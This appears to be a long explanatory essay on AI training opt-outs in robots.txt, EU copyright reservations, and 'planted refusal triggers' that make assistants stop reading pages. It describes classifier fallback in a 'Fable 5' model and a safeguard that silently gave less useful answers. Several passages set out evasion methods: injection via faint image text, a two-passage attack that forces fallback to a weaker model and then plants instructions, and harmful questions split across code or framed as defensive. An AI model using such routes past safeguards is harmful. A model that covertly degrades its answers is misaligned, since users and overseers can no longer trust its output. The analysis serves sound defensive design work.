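The proposal, Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new commands to robots.txt. The owner writes an ordinary group of rules, but puts the name of a purpose where the name of a crawler would normally go:

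```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /recipes/
```

With this group, the owner asks participating companies not to train on anything on the site except the recipes. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a general group marked with an asterisk never counts as a training preference, so the owner has to write a specific one. An owner who blocked all crawlers years ago has therefore stated no training preference under the new system.

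The companies start at different times, and the same lines don't have the same effect at each of them.

| Company | When support starts | What the request does there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 October 2026, with a gradual rollout | Covers training, but a rule that names ClaudeBot takes priority |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Covers training, with a separate control for live answers |
| Google | Early 2027 | Covers training and some live answers in Gemini, unless the site has its own rule for Google |
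| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Covers training, but it is unclear what happens if a rule for GPTBot conflicts with it |
| Meta | No commitment | – |

If a site's robots.txt file already allows ClaudeBot everywhere and the owner later adds the shared opt-out, Anthropic will follow the older ClaudeBot rule, which takes priority, and may train on the site.

The difficulty at Google is that an existing control, Google-Extended, covers both training future Gemini models and grounding in Gemini's apps, which means giving the model retrieved pages to answer from. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google will treat the shared opt-out as a block on Google-Extended. Owners can keep their place in Gemini's answers by specifically allowing Google-Extended, but this also allows training. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse one and keep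 the other.

Microsoft lets publishers control AI training and search grounding separately. Schwartz (2026) explains in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that a publisher can keep articles out of training and still let Copilot cite them, or allow grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding services it sells to other businesses. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will also stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs. Owners who convert their pages gradually could lose the opt-out on unconverted pages sooner, because Microsoft will ignore the old tags across a whole site once it detects a new preference anywhere on it.

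### What the shared request leaves out

The shared opt-out request concerns what companies do with a page after they have it, so a crawler can comply and still download every page. The opt-out therefore won't lower an owner's bandwidth bill. It also doesn't cover an assistant that reads the page live, which is the use planted refusal triggers are meant to stop.

Even "training" has a limited meaning. Google's announcement relies on a definition that the IETF's AI Preferences group has been developing. In the September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the term covers changing the learned parameters of a generative model, so it would not include training a spam filter on someone's blog. The group has not reached consensus on the draft.

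Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, called the shared opt-out "window dressing" because the companies hadn't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. According to Abu-Fadel, he still saw some value in having another control. Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR objected that the opt-out treats silence as permission and that the companies backed a draft before the IETF had finished reviewing it.

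The objection about silence matters because most owners will never edit the file. Keller and Thomson classify an unstated preference as "unknown" and leave companies to decide how to treat it. A company that needs training data has a reason to treat "unknown" as a yes.

Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the announcements followed years of disputes and came nearly two years into an IETF effort. Kelley's draft is an individual submission, and Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, gives its expiry date as 3 May 2027. IETF drafts routinely expire after six months unless renewed. Companies can support a draft that has not been formally approved, and they could also stop supporting it without breaking a standard.

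An earlier promise shows why a start date matters. In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool to let creators decide whether their work could be used in training. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), a blog post quoting TechCrunch, reported that the tool still hadn't appeared seven months later. A former employee told TechCrunch that it hadn't seemed to be a priority. The new opt-out needs much less engineering, because it uses a file the companies already read.

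### Reserving rights under EU law

A robots.txt request can have legal force in the European Union. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis). Rights holders can withdraw that permission by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act also requires companies that make general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting such reservations. A separate exception lets research organisations mine works for scientific research despite a reservation.

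The directive doesn't define "machine-readable", so courts have had to interpret the term. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while building a dataset of captioned images. The picture came from a stock photo agency whose terms of use prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024, Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but suggested that a reservation in ordinary language might be machine-readable, since AI systems can understand it.

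A higher court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 but took a stricter view of the reservation, holding that software had to be able to process it automatically. The court found that Kneschke hadn't shown that technology available in 2021 could do this with the agency's terms. Under that reasoning, a court could decide differently about a page copied in 2026, when a language model could easily have found and interpreted the reservation.

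In October 2024, a court in Amsterdam ruled against several news publishers that had sued HowardsHome, a media monitoring service. The publishers' robots.txt files blocked certain AI crawlers by name, including GPTBot, but didn't mention HowardsHome's crawler, so the court found that the files didn't reserve the publishers' rights against HowardsHome.

No court appears to have ruled on a planted refusal trigger, but most triggers would probably fail the directive's test. Anthropic's test refusal string is machine-readable in the everyday sense, because Anthropic's software recognised it. But it doesn't state that any rights are reserved, and another company's crawler would have had no reason to connect it with copyright. Similarly, a paragraph about nerve agents may stop a model, but nobody could learn from it that the author objects to text and data mining.

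A sentence such as "I reserve the right to text and data mining of this page" would have a much better chance than a refusal trigger of being recognised as an opt-out, and IPTC includes plain-language statements among its 13 recommended opt-out techniques. If an owner put a trigger next to that sentence, the trigger would add nothing to its legal effect. The note that comes with a canary string, a random string used to mark files that should stay out of training, would also be closer to an opt-out than a refusal trigger, because it at least states what the author is refusing.

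Timing is a further problem, because the law is concerned with the copying of the page, which a trigger doesn't affect.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Only rights holders can opt works out of text and data mining, and someone described in an article rarely owns the copyright in it. EU data protection law gives people other rights, including the right to have false personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, erased. AI companies have found these hard to apply to a model. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block answers about the person, which would suppress everything else about them too.

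At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply and showed an error message whenever it reached the name "David Mayer". People soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica reported that the names did not cause errors when developers used OpenAI's models directly, which points to a separate filter on ChatGPT's output rather than a trained refusal.

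Several of the people had a known dispute with OpenAI or a connection to privacy law. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose the bribery. Turley, an American law professor, had complained publicly that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him. Scorza was a board member of Italy's data protection authority, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, didn't know why his name was on the list.

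It was less clear why ChatGPT couldn't write the name David Mayer. Many people online suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, had asked OpenAI to remove his name, but he told The Guardian that he never had. OpenAI told the newspaper that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. ChatGPT could write it again within days, while some of the other names stayed blocked. OpenAI didn't publish the list of blocked names or explain how a name got onto it.

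The filter couldn't distinguish between people who shared a name. One David Mayer, a theatre historian who died in 2023, spent years dealing with the consequences of a wanted militant using his name as an alias. If a similar confusion had put "David Mayer" on OpenAI's list, the block would have affected every other David Mayer. Edwards gave the example of a teacher who couldn't use ChatGPT to sort a class list because it included a pupil called David Faber.

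The blocked names could also serve as planted refusal triggers. Edwards pointed out that adding one to a website's text could keep ChatGPT from processing the site. The researcher Riley Goodside showed that an image could work too. He put a prompt injection containing "David Mayer" in faint lettering on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped without giving the user an obvious reason.

The names took effect only when ChatGPT wrote them, whereas Anthropic's test string takes effect when the model reads it. A summary of a recipe might leave out a name in the page's footer, so the page's author would have had to make ChatGPT repeat it. A name is also harder for readers to recognise as a trigger, because it looks like any other name.

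Since 2023, OpenAI has accepted requests from individuals through an online form. According to its privacy policy, OpenAI may be unable to correct a false statement because of how its models work, but people can instead ask it to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI weighs such requests against the public's interest in the information. Anthropic has a form for reporting answers that may break local law. It also accepts requests to block a web address that appears in Claude's answers, but only with proof that the requester owns the address, which someone named on a stranger's website can't provide.

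Reviewing each request separately is slower than adding a name to a list, but the company can ask which David Mayer is objecting, and to what. Neither company lets the public see which requests it has granted, so someone whose name stops a chatbot still can't easily find out whether a namesake, a complaint or a software fault was responsible.

### Who can refuse for a page

A robots.txt file lets whoever controls a server set crawling rules for everything on it. EFF, an American digital rights group, noted in December 2023 that blocking crawlers on your own website wouldn't protect your posts on social networks and forums. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2024 position paper that robots.txt was incomplete because many creators don't control the websites where their work appears. The people described on a page have even less control, and they may not want what its author wants.

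Keller and Thomson's draft would let several parties state preferences about the same page. The strictest preference would apply unless the parties had another way to resolve the conflict. This rule is cautious and simple for copyright, but it works badly if everyone a page mentions can object. Suppose an amateur theatre's page names the 12 members of its cast, and each has a 10% chance of objecting to AI use. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is about 72% (1 − 0.9^12). One person's objection would then hide the whole production from AI systems, including the other 11 people's credits.

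If people could veto the use of any text about them, those with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so. A landlord could block a tenant's account of unsafe housing, and a politician could block a voting record. But if only the author could opt out, a person whose home address appears in a stranger's post would have no say. The fairest response in that case would be to withhold the address and leave the rest of the page available. Neither robots.txt nor a planted refusal trigger can do that, because robots.txt rules apply to whole paths and a trigger can stop an AI system's entire reply.

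Who made the refusal also matters. Keller and Thomson note that a robots.txt rule implies only that it came from the server. A trigger is even weaker evidence of who made it, because anyone who can edit a page or leave a comment can plant one. If a company treated every trigger as the author's wish, a hostile commenter could refuse on the author's behalf.

### Training and reading

The draft separates training from "AI use", which means giving a page to a generative model as input, because someone may agree to one and not the other. A novelist might welcome an assistant that helps readers look up a character, yet object to a model that learns to imitate the novel's style. A person who has left a violent partner might worry less about a model trained two years ago than about an agent that can find this week's posts.

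The effects also last for different lengths of time. If an owner changes a page, an assistant that reads it tomorrow will get the new version. Blocking a training crawler affects only future collection. Fox points out that a model retains what it has already learned from a site, so mistakenly allowing training is much harder to undo.

The shared opt-out covers training but not reading, and a planted refusal trigger does the reverse. Someone who uses only one of them hasn't made clear what they want for the other use. If a blogger plants a trigger and leaves robots.txt unchanged, a company has no good reason to conclude that the blogger accepts training. It would be equally wrong to conclude that every site owner who uses the shared opt-out wants assistants to refuse to read the site.

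### Readers who depend on an assistant

Blocking AI systems from a page can also block people who use them to read it. A blind reader may use an assistant to describe a chart, someone with dyslexia may ask it to simplify a long paragraph, and a recent immigrant may need it to translate the text. The page's author may have been thinking only of scrapers.

The draft's definition of "AI use" excludes a page that the user gives directly to the model, so a reader who pasted in the text would not be going against the author's stated preference. The group has not yet decided whether giving the assistant a link counts as providing the page directly, a question that matters most to people who find copying a long page difficult. The draft also counts translation, transcription and text-to-speech as part of search when they make results more accessible, but it does not count summaries.

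Copyright law offers a precedent for limiting an author's control when a reader needs another format. Since 2018, EU rules have allowed blind people and others with print disabilities to make accessible copies of written works they can lawfully use, without the rights holder's permission. It is unsettled whether an AI assistant's description of a page would qualify.

A planted refusal trigger can't make an exception for a user who needs help with a page, because the model receives the same text whoever asked for it. An assistant could apply a stated preference differently for that user, although it would have to rely on the user's word or on its settings. Requiring proof of a disability before reading someone an ordinary page would be a poor solution.

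Hidden triggers can affect blind visitors even when they don't use AI. Screen readers, which turn a page's text into speech, often read out text that the owner has moved off the screen or coloured to match the background. A blind visitor might hear a paragraph about nerve gas that sighted visitors don't see. The owner can mark the paragraph so that screen readers skip it, but AI agents that rely on the same accessibility information may then skip it too.

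## How refusals were redesigned in 2026

A planted refusal trigger protects a page only if the AI system stops reading the page after the refusal. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose safety classifiers can pass a refused request to an older Claude model, which may then read the page. The classifiers also stopped many harmless requests, and Anthropic relaxed the classifiers twice within three months.

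### What a refused request returns

Fable's classifiers check both the model's input and its output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the results of both stages determine whether they are blocked.

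A refusal usually names one of five categories, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

| Category | What it covers | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware or attacks on computers | No |
| bio | Help with dangerous biological methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
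| general_harms | Other subjects that Anthropic's usage policy restricts | No |

Anthropic charges for refusals in three of the categories to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose those three because their false-alarm rates are low. A planted passage about biology can therefore cost a developer money. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a developer whose software sends it a 10,000-token page would pay about 10 cents for the refusal, and would pay again if another model answers.

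### What happens to a page with a planted trigger

When someone asks Fable 5.1 in the Claude app to summarise a blog post, the app fetches the post and adds its text to the conversation, including any planted paragraph about a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including web results and files, so they can block a request because of text the user never typed.

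If they do, the app runs the same request on Opus 5, or on Opus 4.8 if the block concerned hacking. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Opus has its own safeguards and may refuse too. If it answers, the trigger has caused a short delay and perhaps a slightly worse summary.

The blog's owner learns nothing from this, because Opus can work from the text already in the conversation. The server log probably records one ordinary visit, as it would if Fable had read the post without difficulty.

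This switch happens by default in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who build on Claude have to set it up.

| Where Claude reads the page | What happens after a block |
|---|---|
| Claude's web, mobile and desktop apps, Claude Code and Cowork | Opus tries the request, unless the user has turned switching off |
| Developer interface, no fallback set up | The software receives a refusal and no complete answer |
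| Developer interface, fallback set up | Another Claude model tries the request, and the response names the model that answered |
| Message batches, for processing many requests together | The result counts as "succeeded" but contains a refusal, and the developer has to resubmit it |
| Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents | The turn ends and the session goes idle |

Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three themselves. Some blocks have no recommended fallback, including those for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The fallback setting doesn't apply to model calls that an agent's tools make, so a trigger could still stop part of a job even when the main process has a fallback.

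Fallback also changes the problem that Frichette called a "sticky" denial of service, in which a page left in the saved history blocked every later reply. For about an hour after a switch, the developer interface usually sends later requests in that conversation directly to the model that answered. Any planted text still in the history now keeps the conversation on Opus instead of ending it.

A trigger therefore works best against software whose developer has done nothing to handle refusals. If Fable always refused a page and Opus refused it 20% of the time, the trigger would block every reading without fallback to Opus, but only 20% of readings with it. These figures are invented because nobody appears to have published a test of Fable on ordinary pages with planted triggers.

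### A trigger can lead to a weaker model

Falling back can make a user less safe if the page also contains a prompt injection. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on tasks that contained planted harmful instructions and counted how often the system followed them. These tests included fallback but not Anthropic's extra protection against prompt injection.

| Test | Share that fell back to Opus | Attacks that succeeded after fallback | Attacks that succeeded when Fable answered |
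|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of known attacks | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | about 64% | about 88% | 0% |
| Browsing | about 16% | about 12% | about 0.9% |

The 88% and both browsing success rates are calculated from Anthropic's totals. The tasks that fell back may also have differed from the rest, but Anthropic attributes most of the weak performance on the coding tests to the fallback model.

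An attacker could try to exploit this by planting two passages on a page, one to make Fable hand over to Opus and another to give Opus a harmful instruction. Anthropic doesn't report whether planted text or the task itself caused the fallbacks, so the tests don't show how well such an attack would work. Anthropic's extra protection would make the attack harder. Probes that look for planted instructions reduced the stronger attacker's overall success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, and no browsing attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 when Anthropic also checked the agent's actions.

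### The cost of false alarms

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both harmful requests and false alarms, but most of the sessions that triggered the safeguards could still have been harmless. For example, suppose the safeguards interrupt 50 of every 1,000 sessions, and only one of the 1,000 involves a harmful request, which they always catch. Then 49 of the 50 interrupted sessions, or 98%, are harmless.

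Anthropic accepted many of these interruptions on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the classifiers block some probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model. A larger margin helps people who plant triggers, because their text only has to look suspicious.

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after the US government restricted foreign access to it. The government was responding to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also wrongly flagged more routine coding and debugging.

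A personal blog, rentierdigital.xyz, describes how this affected a benchmark by the BridgeMind project. Opus 4.8 took over nine of the 12 debugging tasks, and BridgeMind gave Fable zero on each. Fable's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. This is weak evidence about programming in general, but it shows how an average across all sessions can hide frequent interruptions in one kind of work.

Anthropic then narrowed the safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in testing. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained it. Questions about symptoms or school biology became much less likely to cause a fallback, but questions about virology and toxicology still caused them.

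On 1 September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Some of that drop came from a policy change rather than from the classifier getting better at recognising harmless work, because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for security flaws in source code. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a new figure for all sessions to replace the 5%.

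Anthropic may have lost business because of the interruptions. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Most of these false alarms probably came from the classifiers rather than the model's trained refusals. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its additional safeguards on harmless questions about sensitive subjects. The model refused none of them through the developer interface and 0.34% with the Claude app's usual instructions. Those tests used single questions, so they don't show how the model would react to a long page with one alarming paragraph.

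### Documents at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has separate rules for commands and for hazardous material in documents. Under the February 2025 edition, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so a model should treat a command in a web page as information. The same edition allows a model to transform hazardous information that the user has provided, for example by translating it. It is less clear whether a page that an assistant finds for itself counts as provided by the user.

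Those rules apply to the model, but a separate classifier can still intervene. OpenAI described a two-stage check for GPT-5, in which a fast classifier looks for biology content and a reasoning model then determines whether the response falls into a dangerous category. If the second stage works as intended, a paragraph about a virus shouldn't block a harmless summary. But GPT-6 Astra's refusal of the fingerprinting script suggests at least one newer OpenAI system still reacts to planted text.

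Google's published defences mainly target commands. In June 2025, the company described how Gemini handles emails and files in Google's office software. Classifiers filter out malicious instructions, and Google adds reminders to the prompt telling the model to stick to the user's task. Google doesn't appear to have published an equally clear rule for a document that merely discusses a forbidden subject. Gemini's response to such a document can also depend on the product, as it did in Cohen's malware test.

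### Judging the request apart from the page

Asking for a summary of a gardening blog is harmless, whatever the blog contains. A classifier that checked only the request would not be triggered by a planted paragraph about weapons, and malware authors could no longer use such a paragraph to stop a scanner.

The main objection to having classifiers ignore files is that people would put harmful requests inside them. Someone could upload a file containing a question about making a nerve agent and ask the model to answer the question in the file. The classifier would not detect the harmful request. In January 2026, Anthropic described a more elaborate version, in which an attacker scatters a harmful question across the functions of a program and asks the model to piece it together and respond.

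A company could deal with much of this by checking the answer. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous wherever the question came from, while a summary of a gardening blog is harmless even if the blog mentions nerve agents. The classifier would still need to read the document, because an answer like "yes, heat it for longer" only makes sense alongside the question. But it wouldn't block a harmless answer just because the source contained alarming words.

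This wouldn't catch everything. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1's safeguards, split attacks into requests that looked defensive or educational. In four sessions it got a working exploit, but only after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. An AI agent can also cause harm through its actions before it writes an answer, so its actions need a separate check.

Some harmless-sounding requests are dangerous because of the document they involve. Translating a real weapons manual could help someone who can't read the original, so a company has good reason to block it. A site owner could exploit this exception to trigger refusals only by publishing dangerous information, which would be much worse than letting an assistant summarise the site.

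### Marking fetched text as data

Developers can also change how a page looks to the model. In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested a method called spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. One version puts a special character between the words of a document. In their experiments on GPT models, spotlighting reduced the success rate of planted commands from over 50% to under 2%.

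This would weaken a trigger that is a command, such as a sentence telling AI systems to stop reading. It would do little against forbidden-topic text or documents like TabooRAG's, which contain no commands.

Marking text reduces safety little, because the classifiers can still read everything, but it can make an agent less useful. A programmer may want an agent to follow the installation steps in a project's files, and an agent that treated every instruction there only as information would not finish the job. The programmer can solve this by telling the agent which file to follow, but then has to trust whoever can edit that file.

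### A test refusal outside the conversation

Until Anthropic disabled its test refusal string, Claude recognised the string in ordinary text, so anyone could put it on a web page to make Claude refuse. A company could instead let developers request a test refusal through a setting sent separately from the conversation. Anthropic already does this for fallback, which developers turn on with a parameter that a web page can't change.

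With such a setting, an editor couldn't have stopped TomWikiAssist by posting a string on its talk page. Site owners would lose a trigger, but no safeguard would be weakened, since the string never identified harmful content. Developers would regain a reliable way to test whether their software correctly handles a real refusal from Claude, including any switch to another model. They can already imitate a refusal by feeding their program a saved response, but that doesn't test how it handles a real one.

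### Leaving out the offending passage

An assistant could drop the passage that caused the refusal and read the rest, much as Gemini filters out malicious instructions. A user would get a summary of the gardening blog without the paragraph about weapons. This would defeat most planted triggers, unless the owner put alarming text throughout the page.

The software first has to find the passage that triggered the refusal. Anthropic's refusals give a category but don't identify the sentence or document responsible. Removing the whole turn, as Anthropic advises, could discard a long page because of one paragraph.

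Attackers could also use this design to hide text. On a page that anyone can edit, someone could add a few alarming words to a paragraph of criticism, and an assistant that dropped the paragraph would give a more favourable summary. Li and colleagues suspected that a filter in their experiments had similarly removed genuine passages and left the planted one. A malware scanner should never skip text because it contains alarming words, since an attacker could put them next to malicious code.

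Leaving a passage out of a summary can be safe if the assistant says it has done so. The omission is riskier when the missing text might change the answer, such as a warning in a medicine leaflet that mentions a lethal dose.

### Telling the user what went unread

Fable 5 originally had one safeguard that users couldn't see. When the model recognised a request to help develop advanced language models, it could give a less useful answer without telling the user. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

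Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Secrecy would be particularly harmful with a planted trigger, because a user might blame the page's author for a poor summary, not knowing that a safeguard had limited the model's answer.

Fable's current notices disclose the switch but can mislead users about its cause. In Anthropic's example of a blocked response, the explanation is that "this request" could enable cyber harm. Someone who only asked for a summary of a page might think they had done something wrong. A more useful notice would identify which page's contents triggered the safeguard.

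An agent's report should also list any documents the agent couldn't read. Developers can't rely on how a session ended to find these. Anthropic warns that a refused turn in Managed Agents can have the stop reason "end_turn", so software has to check a second field for the refusal.

An accurate notice doesn't stop a trigger from working. It may help an attacker learn which text causes a block, but an attacker can already find that out by testing, and the honest user needs to know that the work is incomplete. A notice can also help an owner who planted a trigger in good faith, if the assistant passes on a readable statement from the owner and the user decides to respect the owner's wishes.

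### Checking for an opt-out before reading

A company can handle a site owner's objection before any of the site's text reaches the model. Anthropic's Claude-User already follows robots.txt when it fetches a page for a user. If the file disallows the page, the assistant can tell the user so and continue with other sources. Because the page never enters the conversation, it can't block later replies or cause the user to be switched to another model.

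The shared opt-out that four companies announced in October covers training but not live reading. A similar opt-out for reading would give owners a reason to stop planting triggers, but only if they believed that companies would honour it. It would work across companies, so owners wouldn't have to find out what each classifier blocks. It would also leave the safeguards against weapons and hacking unchanged, because the assistant would check the owner's preference separately.

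Attackers could misuse a preference declared in robots.txt less easily than a refusal trigger, because commenters usually can't edit a site's robots.txt file. Malware authors would still try to exempt their code from inspection, so a security scanner should examine a suspicious package regardless of any preferences declared in its files.

This check wouldn't stop a user from copying the page into the chat. A company could repeat the owner's statement if the pasted text included one, but couldn't reliably tell where other text had come from. Someone who pasted a neighbour's blog post would get the same summary the neighbour would get when checking their own draft.
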